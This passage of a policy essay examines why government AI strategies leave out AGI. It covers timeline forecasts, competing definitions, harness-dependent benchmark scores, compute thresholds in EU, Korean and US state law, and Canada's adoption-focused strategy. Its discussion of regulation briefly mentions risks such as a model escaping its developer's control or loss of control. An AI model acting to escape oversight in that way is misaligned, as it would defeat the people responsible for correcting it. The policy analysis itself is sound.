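In November 2025, more than 70 AI scientists asked the Commission President to retract her remark about the new date, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* reports that their letter said the Commission had relied on statements by technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The signatories argued that such statements reflect commercial interests and are not peer-reviewed evidence. Two critics, Shrishak and Birhane, wrote in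 *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that the number of signatories had passed 200.

The objection to the sources is fair, because executives who are raising money have an interest in short timelines. But the weakness of the sources for 2026 does not show that the 2050 forecast is correct. The Commission told RTÉ that it was not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. Its spokesperson said that planners should prepare for "different scenarios" rather than tie their plans to forecasts made five or ten years ago. This is a considerable retreat from the speech, but it is a better position because it no longer depends on choosing a year.

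Current forecasts give no agreed year for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Under its demanding definition, an AGI must be able to perform at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in non-physical occupations, in every sector, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

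The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall probability of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability wouldn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. Combining medians this way isn't exact, but it shows that many experts still expect AGI no earlier than von der Leyen's old date.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026, their forecasts were October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has an easier test. The dates are about four years apart because the two questions define AGI differently. Negele and colleagues consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, if it means matching or exceeding people at most economically useful cognitive work.

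Part of the disagreement is about whether recent progress will continue. METR, a research group, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predict that AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes fast progress very seriously, estimated in its "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" that the length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in little more than a year. But most human work differs from long computer tasks, so fast progress on those tasks doesn't give a definite date for when AI could do most human work.

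The panel may also be too cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. This suggests that a government should not treat the panel's median as the earliest date worth considering, though it does not justify shifting the 2050 date by a fixed amount, because a benchmark is far easier for AI to master than an occupation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

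### A ten-year plan adopted in 2026

If a government adopts a ten-year AI plan at the end of 2026, the plan will end in 2036, the same year as the American council's 20-year forecast. Whether the drafters expect AGI within those ten years depends on which forecast they consult.

| Forecast | Expected date of AGI | Position relative to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Inside |
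| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | Inside |
| Negele and colleagues | Plausible from 2030 to 2040, or earlier | Partly inside |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | Outside |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Outside |

The experts in the last row give the latest dates, and their median falls outside the planning period, but their answers also imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If the probability rises evenly from now until then, the chance by the end of 2036 is roughly 15%. If it rises slowly at first, the chance might be nearer 10%. A drafter who reads only the last row can cite a respectable panel for leaving AGI out, but that panel still leaves something like a one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives during the plan.

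Whether a one-in-ten chance justifies doing anything depends on the cost. Imagine a team of ten officials who track progress in AI, prepare emergency plans and rehearse them with other ministries. It costs €2 million a year, or €20 million over the plan. If the chance of AGI is 10%, the team pays for itself when it would prevent more than €200 million of losses in the case where AGI arrives:

0.10 × €200 million = €20 million

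At 2%, the team would have to prevent €1 billion in losses. The relevant figure is the loss it could prevent, which may be far smaller than the total damage. A government that thought preparation useless would be right to save the money. Still, €200 million is not much to prevent in an event that could disrupt most office work in a country, and €20 million is only 0.4% of the €5 billion that Germany planned to spend on AI by 2025.

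The same calculation counts against expensive measures. Rebuilding the tax system for an economy with little paid work could cost many billions and do real harm if AGI did not arrive. If the chance of AGI is 10%, a government would need a very large and fairly certain benefit to justify starting now. The belief that AGI is far off is a good reason to leave such reform out of a plan for 2036, but a much weaker reason to leave out the team.

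A finance ministry could object that almost any unlikely disaster would pass this test if somebody imagined large enough losses, and that governments cannot afford a team for each. That is true, and it is a reason to compare AGI with other risks on the same terms. The team would also be useful without AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts thus consider such a disaster more likely by mid-century than AGI. The council's 2016 argument applies fairly well here, since the same preparation is worthwhile whether or not AGI arrives, but in this case it supports including the measure.

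Preparation time also matters. Suppose that training enough inspectors and passing the laws they need takes five years. If AGI arrives in 2040, four years after the plan ends, the work has to begin in 2035, while the plan is still in force. A drafter who asks only whether AGI will arrive by 2036 would miss this. It is more useful to add the preparation time and ask whether AGI might arrive by 2041. The panel's answers imply a probability of more than 20% that it will.

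Drafters who still find AGI too speculative could have the plan commit the ministry to reopening the question if, say, the expert panel's median forecast moved earlier than 2041 or AI systems reached one of a few named milestones. This would take almost no effort, and it would matter most in countries that leave a strategy unrevised for four to eight years.

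## Leaving AGI out because it cannot be defined, and what laws use in its place

A promise to reopen a plan when AI reaches a milestone is useful only if officials can tell when that has happened. Being able to tell matters even more in law. If a law required companies to submit any AGI for inspection before release, a company would have to know in advance whether its model was an AGI, the regulator would have to be able to prove it, and a judge would have to settle any dispute. The problem is milder in budgets. If a ministry set aside €50 million for "AGI research", almost every laboratory that works on language models could apply, and auditors could hardly object to how the laboratories spent the money.

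AGI has no agreed definition, so anyone drafting a law that uses the term has to choose one and defend it. Companies have an interest in which definition is chosen. A company may please investors by announcing that it has built AGI, but once the law imposes inspections and fines on AGI, the same company has a good reason to tell the regulator that its model falls just short of the definition.

A strategy creates no duties, so it can discuss AGI without settling any of this, much as governments promise "trustworthy AI" in their strategies without a test for trustworthiness. The lack of a definition is a good reason to leave AGI out of a statute, but it is a much weaker reason for a strategy to omit it.

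### Eight definitions of AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI that forecasters and companies use. Language models drafted most of the text, as the researchers disclose, but people checked the references.

| Definition | What the AI must do |
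|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory |
| Autonomous goal pursuit | Set and pursue complex goals without people specifying the methods |
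| Recursive self-improvement | Automate all or nearly all AI research and development |
| Scientific research automation | Do original research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment |
| Transformative AI | Change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution |

The same system could pass some of these tests and fail others. A model could do the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers as well as they do, but act only on instruction and forget everything when a conversation ends. It might well count as AGI under economic task completion, but it would fail autonomous goal pursuit, and its lack of memory would lower its score for cognitive equivalence. A model that could run an AI laboratory by itself but not keep a small firm's accounts would qualify under recursive self-improvement and fail most of the other tests.

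Sarma and colleagues mainly define AGI by whether a system can do most economically valuable work, even though "most" is vague. Using this definition in a national law would add another difficulty, because countries do different kinds of work. A system that could do all office work but no physical work might be able to do most of the valuable work in Luxembourg, but well under half of it in a country that depends mainly on farming and mining. Read literally, the definition would count the same software as AGI in one country but not in the other.

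The term "transformative AI" is even less suitable for a law meant to prevent harm, because nobody could confirm that the law applied until the transformation was under way.

Cognitive equivalence comes closest to a usable test because it produces a score. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025, adapted tests that psychologists use on people and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. A legislature would still have to choose a pass mark. Sarma and colleagues report that current systems have critical deficits in areas including long-term memory, yet if the ten areas count equally, a system with no long-term memory could score 90%. People would still disagree about whether such a system is AGI, which the test was meant to settle.

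Writers can easily slip from one definition to another. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence as machines that outperform people at every task, but in their chapter on definitions, such a system only has to do most jobs as well as a typical person. Those are very different systems, and if a law contained both descriptions, a company could easily dispute which one applied.

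Forecasts also depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND report discusses, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

Even with an agreed definition of AGI, people would still disagree about when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. But definitions do affect what people want governments to do. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

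### Existence, deployment and transformation

Even with a single definition of AGI, lawmakers would have to decide when a legal duty begins. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or national security. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

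The gaps between these stages may be long or short. Productivity gains across American manufacturing appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months, and companies can distribute software far faster than factories can replace machinery. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own deployment.

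A safety ministry and a labour ministry would want different triggers. Safety rules should depend on what an AI system can do, because if it could help somebody attack a power grid, waiting for widespread use would be too late. Retraining programmes can respond to changes in wages and employment as they occur. A law whose only trigger was the achievement of AGI would probably suit one of them badly.

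Sarma and colleagues suggest more concrete signals for reconsidering plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Neither signal requires a definition of AGI. The share of AI research that is automated would still be hard to verify, because the companies doing the research hold most of the evidence and would have to agree on how to measure that share.

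Some dangers may also arrive before AI meets any definition of AGI. A model can help people find weaknesses in software without being able to teach a class or run a company. For this reason, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie their safety procedures to specific dangerous capabilities. A lawmaker worried about cyberattacks could do the same without discussing AGI.

### How policy documents define AI itself

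Governments made policy on AI without agreeing on what AI was. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) examined 40 English-language documents published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen of them (38%) made recommendations about AI without defining it, so the lack of a definition can't fully explain why policymakers left AGI out of similar documents.

Krafft and colleagues also found that the definitions of AI in policy documents differed from those that researchers preferred. Of the policy definitions, 57% mainly compared AI with human thought or behaviour, while researchers were more likely to define it by how well a system solves a problem or reaches a goal. Only 18 researchers wrote their own definitions, but 72% of those definitions avoided the human comparison. In a separate survey, about two-thirds of the 86 researchers preferred definitions of that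 kind. The word "human" appeared in 62% of policy definitions, compared with 28% of researchers' definitions.

The policy sample mixed texts from governments, campaign groups and companies, so it shows how people wrote about AI policy at the time but not how ministries defined AI.

Krafft and colleagues worried that comparing AI with humans would draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. Earlier research had found that city employees didn't regard automated licence-plate readers as AI, although 80% of the researchers in the new survey did. An official who thinks of AI as a machine that resembles a person may well overlook these readers.

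They preferred the OECD's definition, which describes a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The EU later used similar wording in its AI Act, which defines AI systems as machines that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Act's definition does not refer to human intelligence, which makes it much easier to apply, because an inspector can look at what a system does without deciding whether it thinks like a person.

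AGI is harder to define in this way. Most definitions set a level of ability by comparison with people. Without that comparison, they would describe only a system that can do many things, which is roughly what the EU means by a general-purpose AI model.

### Two scores for one model

A law that defined AGI by a score on a difficult test would leave much room for dispute, because a model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrated this. ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, published two results for the model on the same benchmark on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under the other.

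ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games. An AI model needs software, called a harness, to pass it information and carry out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. A second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

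If a law had defined AGI as any system that scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have qualified only with OpenAI's features. Legislators would have to specify both the harness and the reasoning setting, because Astra's results in the standard harness also depended on that setting. It scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at the low one, but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. They would probably also have to set a spending limit, since one run cost as much as $49,791.

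Either harness is defensible. The standard one allows a fair comparison between companies. The higher score seems more relevant to safety because, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's documented interface. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on the benchmark to clearing every level. A regulator could therefore test a model, find it well below the legal threshold, and later discover that somebody had raised it above the threshold with a different harness, without retraining it.

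According to TNW, OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% score, while ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

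ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. On that view, failing the test is evidence that a system is not AGI, but passing it does not show that the system is AGI. A test that triggers a legal duty, by contrast, should be one that a system can pass only if the duty ought to apply to it. ARC Prize also plans to replace its benchmarks as AI improves, and few legislatures could amend a statute that quickly.

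### The EU AI Act

Lawmakers have mostly used tests other than whether a system is AGI. Drafters may have considered AGI and dropped it because they couldn't define it, but that is an inference, since statutes seldom record what legislators rejected. The tests they chose are at least consistent with that explanation, because all of them give regulators something more definite to check.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can handle a wide range of tasks and are suitable for use in many other systems, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*EU AI Act*, 2024). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a rule of thumb that a model counts if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers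 perform. Elsewhere, the Commission extends this rule to models that generate images from text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model that can do only narrow tasks may fall outside the rules even if its training exceeded 10^23 FLOP.

Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model openly, including its internal parameters, don't have to provide the documentation.

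Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Open release doesn't remove these duties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still includes the threshold, although the Commission has described the threshold as under review.

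A model that exceeds the 10^25 figure is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the same category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months. The law thus has another way around the problem of definition, which is to name the people who will decide and let them weigh the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked whether most of its expert panel would agree that AGI exists. The disadvantage of the law's approach is that a company can't be sure how a model will be classified before building it.

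An AGI on sale in Europe would almost certainly count as a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. If it were among the most advanced models, it would also count as a model with systemic risk, however much computing power had been used to train it. The Commission considers loss of control over a model to be one of these systemic risks, so the Act covers some of the dangers people associate with AGI without naming it.

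The Act is less certain to cover a model before its release. Under *Recital 97*, the definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market. Yet AGI would probably first exist inside a company, as Sarma and colleagues expect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows this exclusion, because the duties also apply when a company uses a model internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. A company whose AGI designed its next commercial model could argue that this was research, and the Commission could answer that the research was essential to the product. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a purely military AGI.

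If some companies had superintelligence, a model that only matched people at most work would fail the comparison with the most advanced models. The stricter duties might then apply to it only because of the compute threshold or a decision by the Commission, even though it was as capable as before.

### South Korea, California and New York

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Officials described its safety duties for frontier AI as the first of their kind in law, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). The Act calls these systems "high-performance AI". The science ministry's notice for the accompanying decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk (*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a 2026 overview by the law firm Cooley). Operators of systems above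 the threshold may have to adopt a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life.

An AGI that needed less compute would not be high-performance AI, but its operator might still have duties because of how it was used. The Act has separate rules for "high-impact AI" in sensitive areas, and Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both sets of rules. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists the assessment of school pupils as one sensitive area. If a school used such an AGI to grade pupils, the operator would need to arrange human supervision of the grading but would not have to examine what else the system could do.

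A high threshold may be deliberate. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government narrowed the rules to reach as few organisations as possible. A threshold of 10^26 would suit a government that wants safety duties in law without burdening its own companies, whatever its view of AGI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish information about each new one and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model escaping its developer's control. They must also send the state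 summaries of the risks from their internal use of these models. The Californian law could therefore cover an AGI that its developer never released, while it is unclear whether the European law would.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. In both states, a small company whose AGI crossed the compute threshold would have lighter duties than a large company with an equally capable system.

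| Law | Trigger | Main duties | How an AGI might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Wide range of tasks; as a guide, more than 10^23 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Use only for research before release |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Use only for research before release |
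| South Korea, high-performance AI | At least 10^26 FLOP | Risk management and user protection | Training with less compute |
| California | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publication of safety information and incident reports | Training with less compute |
| New York | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publication of a safety plan and incident reports | Training with less compute, or a smaller developer |

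### How to calculate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which is one reason it appeals to lawmakers. For most language models, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each usually a word or part of one. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count toward the total.

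One of the Commission's own examples, which PPC Land reproduces, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives:

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This matches the Commission's figure and falls just short of 10^23. A much larger model, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would need:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

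| Threshold | FLOP | The larger model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU guide for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 360 times the threshold |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 3.6 times the threshold |
| South Korea, California and New York | 10^26 | 36% of the threshold |

The Commission would therefore presume that this model poses systemic risk, but the frontier rules in South Korea, California and New York would not apply to it. To reach 10^26 operations, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same training text, or about 42 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

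Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware they used. The Commission gives the example of a model with only 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of processing on Nvidia H100 chips, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip, or roughly half its advertised maximum. Such estimates depend on how busy the chips were, so two honest engineers could disagree about whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to compute, since this model used almost nine times as much as the one with 3.8 billion.

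The thresholds count the total operations used over the whole of training, but even specialists confuse this with operations per second. IAPP gives the South Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second, and Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe training compute. Performing 10^26 operations every second would take something like 100 billion H100 chips.

### Where compute fails as a proxy

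Compute thresholds are meant to identify capable models. The European Commission describes the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations as a way to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far, and estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros. The approach works fairly well when developers improve their models mainly by training larger ones on more text, but less well when they find other methods.

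For example, the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable overall. OpenAI had put more effort into training GPT-5 to reason after its initial training on text. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, but if the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5.

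Developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose the first AGI takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2030, and the compute needed for an equally capable system then halves each year. The first system would exceed every threshold, but one trained in 2032 would need only 5 × 10^25 FLOP and would no longer count as frontier AI in South Korea or California. By 2035, an equally capable system would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU's presumption. Compute thresholds would probably cover the first AGI, which is likely to be expensive, but exclude cheaper ones that many more people could afford to build.

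Lawmakers have partly allowed for this. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. But lowering a threshold to keep up with more efficient training would also cover older models that used a lot of compute and are no longer remarkable. The EU can avoid that problem by designating a model because of its capabilities, but officials must then judge what the model can do, and the dispute over Astra suggests how hard that can be.

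Sarma and colleagues call compute thresholds crude because the same amount of compute can produce quite different capabilities, and developers can stop training just below the line. Outsiders also often can't check, because companies keep the relevant figures secret. The researchers still see some use for these thresholds, since compute is easier to observe than ability. That seems right as long as exceeding a threshold leads to a closer look at the model, but staying below one is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

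Thresholds that count the compute used to train a single model may also miss an AGI made from several. TNW makes a related point about Astra, whose 99.9% score came from a model together with the software around it. Suppose a company connected six specialised models, each trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the combination could do most human work. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but if regulators counted each model separately, all six would be well below the thresholds in South Korea and California, and none would be an AGI on its own.

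## Leaving AGI out because the plan is about adoption

An economic or digital ministry often writes a country's AI strategy, and its task is usually to get more businesses, schools and public offices to use AI that already exists. AGI is off topic in such a plan, so officials can leave it out without having any view on when it will arrive or how to define it.

This explanation is mostly an inference. Governments write that their plans are about adoption, but that doesn't establish that they left AGI out for that reason. Canada's June 2026 strategy is a good test of the explanation because it is explicitly centred on adoption.

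### What an adoption target measures

A ministry that has to show results needs something to count, such as the share of firms using AI or the number of people it has trained. Suppose 120 of a region's 1,000 businesses use AI, and the government wants 600 to use it. A bakery that starts using AI to predict bread sales adds one to the total, as does a law firm that buys a system able to do everything its lawyers do. The region could reach 600 by persuading enough businesses to adopt existing AI, even if the technology never improved again. The arrival of AGI wouldn't change the total if only the original 120 firms bought it.

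Officials who are judged on AI adoption have little reason to ask how capable AI is becoming. They need to know why firms aren't buying it, so the strategy's chapters cover cost, missing skills and distrust.

Job targets are different because AGI would affect them directly. A system that could do most mental work could also do much of the work in the jobs a government hopes to create. A jobs forecast that leaves out AGI therefore rests on the assumption, probably unintentional, that AGI won't arrive, or won't matter much, before the forecast period ends.

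A country without a frontier AI company may have a further reason to leave AGI out. Its government can't inspect a foreign laboratory's unreleased models or order the laboratory to slow down, so a chapter on AGI might only list concerns. But a country can be exposed to a technology it doesn't produce. Ireland has no nuclear power stations and still monitors radiation. A government with no AI laboratory can protect its power grid against AI-assisted attacks, plan for sudden unemployment and test foreign models once they are on sale. Its lack of control over AGI is a reason to write a shorter and perhaps different chapter, but not obviously a reason to omit the chapter.

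### Canada's "AI for All"

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the strategy on 4 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Evan Solomon, who presented it in Montréal the next day, is minister for AI and digital innovation and also runs the federal economic development agency for southern Ontario. His two roles fit the idea that economic ministries write these plans.

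The text itself, the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), is 50 pages long. The government writes that "adoption will drive AI’s benefits for Canadians", and in the conclusion it describes the plan as deliberately built around the importance of widespread adoption, along with trust, opportunity and sovereignty. Its main targets follow from this:

- The share of businesses using AI should rise from 12% to 60% by 2034.
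- Adoption should help to create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. (A later page has "over 250,000", which is a rather different promise.)
- Up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements should go to young people by 2031.
- Higher productivity should add 3% to GDP, or nearly $200 billion in Canadian dollars.

The first target, 60% by 2034, is steep. Statistics Canada found that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and 14.5% planned to by mid-2026. Reaching 60% would then take an increase of nearly six percentage points a year, more than twice the 2.5 points planned for the year to mid-2026. Of the firms that don't use AI, 78% say they can't see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide.

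A ministry with this problem will naturally fill its strategy with useful things that AI already does. One farm in Saskatchewan uses an AI-built soil map to decide where to put fertiliser. A hospital in Toronto uses a system that warns staff when a patient is about to deteriorate, and unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned it on. These narrow systems are better advertisements for AI than a speculative machine would be. *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026) describes the strategy as a plan for driving AI across the economy over the next ten years, so the government has to use today's examples to promote a technology that may look very different by the end of the plan.

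The targets also depend on how AI develops in the meantime. Metaculus forecasts the "first general AI system" for October 2032, which is after the deadline for the 250,000 jobs but before the one for 60% adoption. If that forecast is right, the government could be helping the last reluctant firms adopt AI when AI can already do most of their office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts would consider this unlikely. The government wants AI to augment workers rather than displace them, but it doesn't discuss what would happen to this aim if employers could buy a system that can do the job without a worker.

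### How the Canadian strategy treats advanced AI

The strategy contains none of the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "strong AI" and "human-level". A search for "general AI" finds one match, in a passage about a research institute in Alberta that supports "general AI literacy". This is a false match, like the one in the invented example of teacher training.

The Government of Canada discusses powerful AI systems but uses terms other than AGI. Its most relevant commitment is to work with "frontier AI companies" and international partners to protect Canadians and critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". It also promises $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track emerging risks, do technical research and publish evaluations of AI models. The institute could study AGI under that remit without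 any change to the strategy.

The government will spend ten times that amount, $500 million, on expanding a regional programme that helps businesses adopt and sell AI, and another $50 million on helping artists and other creators use AI on their own terms. Budgets are an imprecise measure of concern, since evaluating a model costs less than subsidising thousands of firms. But the Safety Institute is also missing from the strategy's list of eleven intended outcomes. The closest outcome is a promise to protect people, particularly children, from AI risks and online harms. It mentions personal information and transparency but not advanced systems.

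The strategy comes closest to discussing AGI in a box about two Canadian organisations, the AI company Cohere and LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is developing AI to oversee the autonomous systems that frontier laboratories are releasing. The government writes that this work puts Canada at the centre of efforts to ensure that "increasingly capable AI remains aligned with human interests". This is one of the main concerns of people who worry about AGI, but the adoption plan discusses it here without using the term.

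The drafters also understand that current AI is general. They note that a single foundation model (a large model that other products build on) can translate, write code, analyse legal questions, sort patients by urgency and help with research. They draw an economic conclusion from this: if one model can do so many things, a country that depends on a foreign one gives others leverage over it. They don't consider what would follow if the list of tasks kept growing.

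Under the four treatments, Canada's strategy only just counts as replacing AGI rather than as silent on it, because its passages on frontier companies and increasingly capable AI concern what advanced systems might do. The government does not say there whether it expects AI to match people at most work, or what it would do in that case. The government writes that AI is "moving faster than any strategy can anticipate" and promises to keep reviewing the plan, but it sets no date for a review and names no development that would trigger one.

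### What happens when researchers summarise the strategy

A summary of the strategy can omit even these brief passages. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) coded each passage in the strategy that committed the government to an action as a policy, and each passage about a risk, barrier or constraint as a challenge. After merging overlapping items, they had 20 policies and nine challenges.

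None of the 20 policies concerns AGI. They range from privacy reform and free AI courses to health data, a supercomputer and support for open-source AI. The Safety Institute's $50 million shares an entry with a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, while the commitment to work with frontier companies doesn't appear at all. The nine challenges are:

- low public trust and knowledge of AI
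- disruption to employment
- privacy, discrimination and online harms
- unequal access
- barriers to business adoption
- dependence on foreign technology
- limits on infrastructure and the environment
- fragmented data
- keeping talent and commercialising research

This independently supports the view that the strategy is about adoption and its obstacles. But someone who read only the 20 policies would wrongly conclude that Canada had made no commitment to deal with the companies building the most advanced AI. Das and colleagues were studying adult AI literacy, so they had no particular reason to keep that commitment separate.

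They then asked 3,200 simulated Canadians to rate the policies. Each was a language model given the characteristics of a real respondent to an international survey of adult skills. Almost all the support ratings (99.5%) were in the upper half of the scale, compared with 35.9% of the effectiveness ratings. The lower figure is weak evidence against the policies, because effectiveness meant improving AI literacy among adults, which a supercomputer, for example, would be unlikely to do. The researchers don't treat the ratings as estimates of public opinion. The ratings also don't show whether Canadians want their government to plan for AGI, since none of the 20 policies mentioned it.

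### Two European plans

AI adoption is almost exactly as low in the European Union, where 13.5% of companies used AI in 2024, according to the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, a non-binding plan published on 9 April 2025. The Commission wants to raise that share, train more people and make the AI Act easier to comply with, but its plan still mentions AGI twice.

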